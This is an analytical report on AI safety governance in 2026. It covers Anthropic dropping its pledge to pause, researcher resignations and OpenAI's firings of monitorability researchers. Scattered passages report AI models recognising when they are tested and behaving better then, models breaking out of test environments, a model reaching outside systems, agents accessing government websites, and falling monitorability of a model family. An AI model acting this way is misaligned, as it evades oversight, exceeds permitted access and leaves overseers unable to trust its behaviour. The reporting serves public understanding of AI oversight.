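Anthropic was an obvious destination for researchers who had lost faith in OpenAI. Its founders had made the same move in 2021, and the company has since presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading AI developers, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In 2026 two Anthropic researchers resigned with public warnings. The second, Jacob Coxon, thought the company was sincere and did not accuse it of breaking its promises, but he considered its strategy part of the danger.

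### Why a company that fears AI builds it

Anthropic believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and it builds some of the most advanced AI in the world. It defends this by arguing that other companies will build such systems anyway, so it is better for a careful company to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. A careful company there can study the most capable models, which Anthropic called "an essential ingredient" in finding ways to reduce the risks of AI, and can set an example that competitors and lawmakers might copy.

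OpenAI had already made a similar argument in its Charter, so Anthropic needed to show that it would behave differently once it reached the frontier. Anthropic promised to stop if it could not keep its own models safe, whereas OpenAI had offered to stop competing with a safer rival.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) made this promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modelled on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. A chess program would be at level 1. Anthropic put its own models at level 2, because they could provide some information about biological weapons, but it was too unreliable to be useful. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without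 human help. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and stricter checks before release. Anthropic left level 4 undefined, but promised to define it before training any level 3 model.

Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet these requirements. It used "scaling" to mean making AI more capable by any method. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

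Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Otherwise each company could use the others' models to excuse its own, and standards would fall everywhere.

The pledge was more precise than most of OpenAI's promises, and Anthropic reported some small failures to follow the policy. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) still lists those it found in the first year, including a set of tests it finished three days late. The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the change, still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

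Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic said it would promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

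| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When would Anthropic delay a model? | Whenever its safeguards fell behind the model's capabilities | When its safeguards fall short and it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
| Do competitors' actions matter? | No | Yes |
| What is the status of its plans for better safeguards? | Commitments | Mostly public goals, on which it grades its own progress |

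The remaining promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. They do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when a promise to stop would hurt the company most. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

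Anthropic's explanation was that safety is a collective action problem, one that no participant can solve alone. If one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

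Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably. Anthropic had encouraged that impression by advertising the pledge without giving the warning equal prominence.

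The new policy also comes close to permitting the excuse that Anthropic ruled out in 2023, because the company may now justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks. It must explain this reasoning in a published report. If the argument is a major part of the justification, it also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. These are real checks, but the people applying them no longer have a fixed rule to enforce.

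The timing invites some suspicion, because the limits were no longer remote when Anthropic loosened them. Two weeks earlier, the company wrote that it was getting harder to be confident that its models could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, one of the thresholds in the old policy. However, nobody appears to have shown that Anthropic broke the old pledge, and it argued for the change in public, whereas OpenAI changed its mission statement in a tax return. Anthropic later clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but any company is free to do that, so the clarification gave outsiders no new commitment to hold it to.

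### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026, about two weeks before the company replaced its pledge. He published his farewell letter to colleagues. According to Gizmodo, he listed work he was proud of, including research on why AI systems flatter their users, defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and one of the first safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). His last project was on how AI assistants could "make us less human or distort our humanity".

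Mrinank Sharma's warning that the "world is in peril" made headlines. Inshorts' *Anthropic's safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns, warns of 'world in peril'* quotes his next sentence, in which he wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of interconnected crises. He thought humanity's wisdom had to grow as fast as its power to affect the world.

NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* reported that the departing researcher cited conflicts with the organisation's values. That would be a serious charge if he had said which values and decisions he meant, but Gizmodo found his resignation letter so vague that it mocked him for expressing deep concern about "something". NDTV's headline also overstated his role, since he ran one research team.

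The published accounts of Sharma's letter do not mention the new policy, though he may have known that the change was coming. The letter is evidence of little more than a senior safety researcher's unhappiness, and the closeness of the two events is not enough to show that he was protesting against the policy.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data. His work made models more capable, so he was not a safety researcher in the usual sense. He said he was leaving the industry.

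CTech's *Gambling with our lives* gives a full account of Coxon's thread. Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". According to Coxon, the people building these systems sincerely thought AI might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and were not saying so to promote their products. Coxon added that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in public than in private, and that "neither company is acting responsibly".

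He had different complaints about his two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he still considered its efforts genuine.

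The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. But he worried about the future, saying that "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. Monitoring was also getting harder because models now routinely recognise when they are being tested, which he called a daily fact of working with them. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

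Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his first equity would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, which counters the suspicion that talk of extinction is a way of advertising a powerful product. His sacrifice is harder to compare with Kokotajlo's, because Coxon gave up equity he had not yet earned and kept his equity in OpenAI. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic, despite his financial interest in its success.

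His short stay at Anthropic matters more for judging what he knew. He had spent more than two years at OpenAI, long enough to form a reasonable impression of attitudes there, although it is hard for anyone to establish what people have "deeply internalized". Four months is enough to learn how Anthropic's staff justify their work, but probably not enough to learn how its leaders behave when safety and speed conflict.

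### The argument against the race

Coxon wrote a thread for the public rather than a formal argument, but his case against Anthropic can be set out in steps:

1. AI that is much more capable than people could kill everyone, and nobody yet knows how to control it reliably.
2. Anthropic's staff believe this.
3. They also believe that less responsible companies will build such AI if Anthropic does not.
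4. They conclude that Anthropic should try to get there first, despite the risk.
5. Each company that reasons this way adds to the pressure on the others, which leaves everyone less time to solve the problem of control.
6. Such a gamble would require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and a private company should not take it on everyone's behalf.
7. There may be better options, such as agreements between companies or government action, so nobody has grounds for that confidence.

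The fifth step, that Anthropic's participation sped up the race, is mostly implied, but much of the argument depends on it. If Anthropic did not speed up the race, it would be a careful competitor in a race that was going to happen anyway.

Coxon's criticism of Anthropic differs in kind from those Saunders and Adler made of OpenAI. They found a gap between what the company had committed to and what it did, whereas Coxon describes a company doing roughly what it says it does. His objection would remain even if Anthropic kept every promise in its policy, because he thinks its strategy produces the danger the company exists to reduce. In Stahl's terms, this is closer to immanent critique in the strict sense, which judges an institution's professed ideals as well as its behaviour. Coxon accepts Anthropic's deepest aim, that humanity should survive the arrival of advanced AI, but argues that racing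 is a bad way to pursue it.

To settle his argument, one would need to know how much Anthropic accelerates its competitors, how much safer it is than they are, and whether an agreement to slow down is feasible. Evidence of a broken promise would do little to answer these questions.

Fortune's (2026) objection that Coxon did not say what should be done is a little unfair. He wrote that "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack made agreements on pace between American companies more viable. He did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race, and said that stopping one might require a temporary ban on improving models. He also asked researchers to use the moment to "call for different conditions" instead of putting their heads down. But he did not explain how a ban would work, who would enforce it or why China would comply, the parts that Anthropic's defenders doubt.

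### Hubinger and Marks

Most replies to earlier resignations came from executives or press offices. This time, two researchers who still worked at Anthropic confirmed parts of the criticism. Fortune (2026) cites their support as one difference between this episode and at least four earlier exits and group statements.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He described the risk from current models as low, The Straits Times reported.

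Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing how models think, wrote in a personal capacity. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

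Anthropic's official reasoning concerns only what is best for the world and leaves out commercial pressure. When Marks wrote, the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. A company can sincerely believe that it must stay at the frontier for humanity's sake and also have a large financial incentive to believe it.

The two men confirmed less than some readers assumed. They agreed with Coxon about the danger and about what people inside the company believe, but neither endorsed his claim that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and both stayed. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate covering ten years, while Coxon was writing about the end of the decade, a little more than three years away. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, wrote that Hubinger had said his employer was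 not on a path to finding a plan, which is a stronger claim than "not clearly on track".

Still, these are admissions against the company's interest by people whose job is to know. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment science said that the company did not have a plan for controlling the systems it was trying to build, though an outsider might have assumed until then that it did.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to MPR News' request for comment. It had recently said, before Coxon's post, that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict, but it did not address his argument about the race.

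### The case for staying in the race

Stanciuc saw the episode as exposing a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone involved thinks the danger is real but nobody thinks they can stop alone. If that is right, the strongest defence of Anthropic is that the race would continue without one of its more careful competitors if the company left. Anthropic could no longer study the most capable models, including those that recognise when they are being tested. It would also lose influence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that safety frameworks of the kind Anthropic pioneered have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Without a frontier model, Anthropic would also have nothing to offer in a negotiation over slowing down.

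Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose three companies, including Anthropic, are equally likely to build the first superhuman AI, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent if Anthropic does it and 20 percent if either of the others does. The overall risk is then about 16.7 percent, compared with 20 percent if Anthropic drops out, so staying is better. But if Anthropic's presence makes every company hurry, and this adds more than 3.3 percentage points to the risk whichever company wins, Anthropic should have left. If Anthropic's safety advantage is only half what it believes, so that its own risk is 15 percent, that threshold falls to 1.7 points.

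Nobody knows the real numbers, and the people at Anthropic who estimate them have an interest in the answer. Every competitor can tell itself that it is the responsible one. The calculation also leaves out the option Coxon cared about most, in which the companies stay in business but agree to slow down together. Anthropic's defenders can accept that this would be best and still argue that leaving before an agreement exists would make one less likely.

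The computer scientist Cal Newport rejected the whole framework in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He argued that the danger comes from a narrow type of system, agents with hacking tools, few safety checks and permission to run for days unsupervised. Companies could stop building these with almost no loss of revenue, he wrote, because most customers do not need them. He also doubted that agents based on language models could become superintelligent.

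Newport is right that companies choose how much freedom and which tools to give an agent, and that talk of an unstoppable race can hide those choices. His doubt about superintelligence is less persuasive. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models, and a model that can do original mathematics may find dangerous uses for ordinary tools. Newport's claim about revenue also seems optimistic, since an agent that can work for days without supervision is very valuable to a business.

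### What followed

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay without promising anything similar.

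Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and decided not to release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. On 29 September the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provided for internal controls and outside auditors. Four customers had meanwhile sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that a coordinated slowdown violated antitrust law. Even if the lawsuit fails, competitors who agree to slow the improvement of their products may need the government's permission, which would be a practical obstacle to the agreements Coxon wanted.

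It is hard to show that Coxon's resignation caused the events that followed it, because the industry already had strong reasons to slow down by September. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments over the summer, and both companies had paused some of their work. Amodei had also signed the July letter in which AI employees asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, so he had accepted the idea before Coxon resigned. The day after Coxon's post, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had reached outside systems. OpenAI's pause came in the same month that it admitted its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites.

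Coxon's post may have affected the timing of the essay. It had more than 115 million views within about a day, and the chief executive's own head of alignment science had just agreed with it in public, so he had good reason to respond quickly. But a promise to let outsiders work inside the company probably took longer than four days to prepare. Internal drafts or testimony from people who worked on the essay could settle the question, but none appear to be public.

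Coxon had also hoped that governments would help slow the race, but efforts to make safeguards binding stalled in Congress in September. Republican senators blocked quick passage of two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. President Donald Trump, who signed the accord with the companies, had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month.

In February Anthropic had said it could not promise to stop alone. Amodei's essay was consistent with that position, because he asked the whole industry to slow down. He did promise access for outside evaluators before any competitor had agreed to match it. That access would help outsiders check how careful Anthropic is, but would not by itself oblige the company to stop.

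## Objecting while still employed

Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning and stayed in their jobs at Anthropic. OpenAI, by contrast, dismissed several employees who had spoken up: Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, a safety executive in January 2026, and three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. Each time, the company denied that their views on safety were the reason, and at least one of the people dismissed gave a different account.

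In Hirschman's terms, these people had chosen voice over exit. An employee who stays can still see the models and internal records, and may be able to change a decision before it does harm. But the company controls that employee's salary, unvested equity and access, and it usually knows much more than outsiders about why it fired someone.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

The Information first reported Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, OpenAI fired him and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, after an internal power struggle. Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, was an ally of Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman five months earlier.

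On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its models or main research secrets. He showed it to some colleagues and leaders, and after a serious security incident he also sent it to a couple of board members. He said that the leadership was unhappy that he had gone to the board, and that he received a formal warning for it.

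Later, by his account, a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AGI and his loyalty to the company, and OpenAI searched his messages. The alleged leak was a document about the safety measures needed on the way to AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed the sensitive parts first and that OpenAI's staff often shared safety ideas this way. When he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said somebody told him that the company was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised, including those he took to the board, led to his departure.

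Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he sent a document outside the company. They disagree about whether it contained anything secret and whether OpenAI would have fired him for it if he had never written to the directors. Aschenbrenner is the only public source for the remark about the memo, and he has reason to prefer being seen as a whistleblower rather than a leaker.

The memo's claims about security are better supported, since Saunders later told the Senate that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4. Weak security wouldn't excuse a leak, but if OpenAI did warn an employee for telling directors about it, the company was discouraging the kind of report its board needed.

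### The executive who opposed erotica

Much less is public about the executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, officially for sex discrimination against a male colleague. The radio station KFGO, summarising a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, described her as a top safety executive who had opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

Outsiders can rarely check an accusation like this, because companies keep personnel complaints confidential, often for good reasons. The main evidence on her side is that she was dismissed within weeks of objecting. This is fairly weak evidence, because a safety executive at a company that constantly launches products will nearly always have objected to something recently, so a dismissal for any cause would tend to follow an objection. If the discrimination complaint was first made before she opposed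 the product, retaliation would look much less likely.

### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

The dismissals of October 2026 are the best documented, because the three researchers published a four-page letter and OpenAI answered it. Two of the three had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident that summer. OpenAI had let two outside safety organisations examine its internal records on the incident. These were Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), the two organisations had six days, which critics thought too short.

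Tomek Korbak, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI for this review. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, was also involved in the investigation. Both men studied monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, in their case by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Korbak had been trying to find out why monitorability had dropped in Astra, OpenAI's newest family of models. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute before returning in 2025 to OpenAI, where she co-led the programme on safety cases.

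#### The reasons they were given

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been trying to get several companies to agree on commitments to keep their models monitorable, which required a lot of contact with outsiders. In the letter, he and his colleagues wrote that he had checked with his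 managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and discussed the work with directors and top executives. He called the dismissal "pretextual".

Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and by her account she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they didn't. The executive's messages appeared among her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

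Wang concluded from the dismissals that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI gave her a reason unrelated to outside groups, so her own case supports this conclusion only if that reason was false. Korbak's and Balesni's cases support it better.

#### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* on 1 October that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. "Accessing" presumably refers to Wang and the inbox. After the letter appeared, the company wrote on X that it had acted "after a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

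OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with METR, an outside evaluation group. This suggests that their work with METR was at least part of the problem, which fits what Korbak says he was told. But Forlini found that OpenAI's statement to Fortune did not link the dismissals to METR. OpenAI has not published any examples of what they did wrong.

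There may be respectable reasons for this. Describing a leak can reveal the leaked information again, and employers seldom discuss the conduct of named former staff in public. Neither reason explains why OpenAI gave Korbak nothing in writing, since a private letter would have revealed nothing to anyone else. Balesni invited the company to write to the three of them directly and predicted that it would not.

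The researchers also described a rumour inside OpenAI that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and wrote that nobody had ever raised this with them. If the memo was among the reasons for firing them, the investigation was not very thorough, because thorough investigators would have asked for their side. The rumour has no bearing on the investigation if it was only office gossip.

#### A possible explanation

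On 1 September The Information had published an article about a technique behind Astra that raised concerns about monitoring the model. The three deny being its source. They wrote that they had no reason to leak the story, because it undermined their work to get companies to limit models that people cannot monitor.

OpenAI may well have looked for the source of that article, and people who studied monitorability would have been obvious suspects. Bloomberg, which Nolan cites, reported that some of the information under investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A search of the suspects' messages could have revealed other breaches, even if none of the suspects was the leaker. Aschenbrenner described much the same sequence in 2024, when OpenAI searched his messages and found the document he had sent to outside researchers.

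This is a guess, but it would let both sides be mostly truthful. The company would have found real violations, and the researchers would be right that they had only done what their colleagues also did. OpenAI would still have a problem, because when a company's safety staff routinely break a vague rule and nobody minds, the company can later enforce it against any of them it wants to remove.

#### The letter to the safety bodies

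The researchers addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to three bodies that oversee safety at the company: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni do not ask for their jobs back. They make three requests:

1. OpenAI should keep its public commitment to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and should not use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR or to narrow it.
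2. It should preserve the monitorability of its most capable models, and should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further for as long as safety depends on it.
3. It should keep an open culture between its safety researchers and outside experts, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations.

The letter is a particularly clear example of criticizing OpenAI by its own standards. The first request is based on Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The second quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The authors describe themselves as defending a culture that OpenAI already had. They end by reminding their former colleagues that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan staff posted in November 2023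 when they wanted Altman back.

OpenAI accepted the standard. In an internal memo that it shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". OpenAI gave up little by agreeing, since it had already said it wanted two of the three things requested, but it cannot later dismiss the requests as unreasonable.

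#### What would settle it

Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three researchers, that Korbak's job included talking to METR, or that Wang opened an email not meant for her. The main disagreement is over OpenAI's policies, which the company says were clear, while the researchers say that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was writing its policies as it went along. METR, which could say what it received, declined to comment on the dismissals.

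| Disputed point | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Were the rules clear? | Dated copies of the policies, and any instructions to Korbak about dealing with METR |
| Did Korbak or Balesni share secrets? | Their messages to outside organisations |
| Did senior people approve of Balesni's work? | His exchanges with managers, directors and executives |
| Did Wang misuse the inbox? | Her requests to IT, the mailbox's access log, and her message to the executive |
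| Were the stated reasons the real ones? | How OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things |

OpenAI presumably holds nearly all of this evidence. Wang's account is the easiest to check because she makes specific claims about requests and times that would have left records. Inventing such claims would be risky, which is some reason to believe her. The last point matters most and is the hardest to establish, since it depends on cases that OpenAI noticed but did not act on.

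Judging by what is public, the investigators probably found a breach of some rule. Wang admits to opening the email, and half-written policies are hard not to break. It is much less clear that the breaches deserved instant dismissal. Unless it had found something considerably worse than the three describe, an employer worried only about security could have removed Wang's access and told Korbak what not to discuss.

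#### What has happened since

Immediately after the dismissals, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers, although nobody outside the company yet knew what information the three had allegedly shared. By the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

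The researchers' worst fear about METR did not come true. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from inside, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The pilot's protocols cover discussions with employees, how to settle disputes and how to publish results, so they partly meet the third request, at least for staff who deal with these four groups.

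Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff work at OpenAI's offices and review only the company's internal tests of whether its trained models behave as intended. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered in September.

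Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he noted that the company presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He read this as a retreat, though he hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access. A first phase can reasonably be small, so it is too early to say that OpenAI has broken the pledge.

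### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Wang also contributed to a much larger and safer act of voice. According to the researchers' letter, she coined "pacing", the term for a deliberate slowing of AI development that *Pacing the Frontier* made popular in July 2026. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) counted 1,134 signatories from the leading AI companies on 28 July, the day *Pacing the Frontier* came out. Its website later gave 1,171. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394, about a third of the total.

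*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems, and society might need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

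The signatories make the modest request that a slowdown be made possible later and, as Stan pointed out, do not ask anyone to slow down now. Some coverage missed this distinction. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report published by ABC7 Los Angeles, described the letter as urging the government to slow the pace of development.

Company leaders received the letter warmly, and many signed it, including Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Leike, by then at Anthropic, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

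Some employees went further in comments beside their names. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI builds ever better AI, and that no one was willing to stop alone. His colleague Micah Carroll worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development.

### Do numbers protect people?

| Act of voice | Employees involved | Leaders' attitude | Known effect on their jobs |
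|---|---|---|---|
| Letter demanding Altman's return, 2023 | Over 700 | Altman's side welcomed it, the board did not | None |
| Aschenbrenner's memo to directors | 1 | Displeased, by his account | A warning, then dismissal for an alleged leak |
| Right to warn letter, 2024 | 4 at OpenAI, anonymous | Little of it accepted | None |
| Objection to AI erotica | 1 | Opposed, since they planned the release | Dismissal, for a disputed reason |
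| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,171 at several companies | Signed and endorsed it | None |
| Hubinger's and Marks's support for Coxon | 2 | No public reply | None |
| Korbak's and Balesni's outside contacts | 2 | Supportive, they believed | Dismissal, for disputed reasons |

The large groups in the table were safer than the individuals. Their size may have protected them, since a company cannot easily fire 394 people, but in both cases powerful people also wanted what the employees were asking for. In 2023 the staff had Altman and Microsoft on their side, and Gizmodo noted that once Sutskever had signed their letter, only three of the directors who had removed Altman still opposed them. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had the support of their own chief scientists and addressed their request to the US government. No large group of employees has yet publicly demanded something that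 the chief executive of a frontier AI company firmly opposed, so nobody knows how well the size of a group would protect its members in that case.

Objections signed by many people also tend to be milder. More than a thousand people at rival companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it accuses no company of anything. A letter accusing OpenAI of neglecting a particular safeguard would have attracted far fewer signatures.

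Rank seems to help people get heard more than it helps them keep their jobs. The executive who opposed erotica was senior, and Leike ran alignment research but could not get the compute he wanted. Balesni believed that directors and top executives supported his work, but OpenAI fired him.

The law would have given Korbak and Balesni little protection. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal organisation LawAI, who knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups and thought there probably should not be one. He had no firm opinion on whether the firings were right. A memo like the one Aschenbrenner sent to directors is closer to what California's statute now covers, because it stayed inside the company.

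Hubinger and Marks were not part of a large group of objectors, and probably no statute protected their posts. As far as anyone can tell, they were safe because Anthropic tolerated what they said. An employer can withdraw that tolerance, or punish people in ways outsiders never see, such as leaving them out of meetings or passing them over for promotion.

All the employees in the table who kept their jobs had expressed opinions or relied on public facts. Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni were accused of passing on information. Acting in a large group gives little protection against that accusation, because only a few people know any given secret and the company can usually identify them. Those few also know things that outsiders need in order to check a company's promises. They would be much safer if OpenAI wrote down what they may share and with whom, which is the third request in the researchers'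 letter.

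## How much the testimony proves and where this kind of criticism stops

Employees like Korbak and Saunders know things about OpenAI that outsiders cannot check, so their testimony is valuable but hard to assess. Even if all their testimony is true, it does not show whether a company's promises are a good standard for judging the company.

### Who leaves and who speaks

People who resign are not a fair sample of a company's staff, and those who publish their reasons are probably even less representative. By Kokotajlo's count, about 16 of OpenAI's 30 AGI safety staff still worked there in August 2024. Some of them presumably thought the company was doing a reasonable job, but people rarely announce that they are staying. *When Employees Speak Up*, a 2026 paper on financial fraud lawsuits, found that shareholders were more likely to use employees as confidential witnesses against companies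 with dissatisfied staff. This could mean that unhappy people make more accusations, or that badly run companies give their staff more to report.

The problem is serious for claims about what employees in general think, but much less so for claims that something happened. If one person produces a letter threatening his equity, the letter is evidence of the threat regardless of how many of his colleagues were content.

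A poll of the remaining staff would be skewed the other way. Kokotajlo told Goldman that majority opinion and incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside a company. As worried employees leave, those who remain may become more confident without learning anything new.

Some of the researchers who left also had something to gain. Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded a company, and both businesses benefit if OpenAI looks careless. But a researcher who sincerely thought OpenAI careless would also look for a more careful employer, so joining or starting a competitor is weak evidence of motive. Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI. Nonprofits need donors and attention, but they pay far less than the sum he had been willing to give up.

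Huamani (2026) reports a different suspicion, that talk of extinction is meant to promote the product. This is more plausible for executives preparing to sell shares than for people who have just left the company.

Confidentiality makes vague accusations hard to interpret. Leike gave no example of a product that had pushed safety aside, and readers could not tell whether he had any he was not allowed to share. Statements made with legal protection or under questioning are a useful comparison. Saunders named a model and a security failure before the Senate, and Campbell described a particular release in court. Sharma's letter, as the press reported it, does not identify any specific decision.

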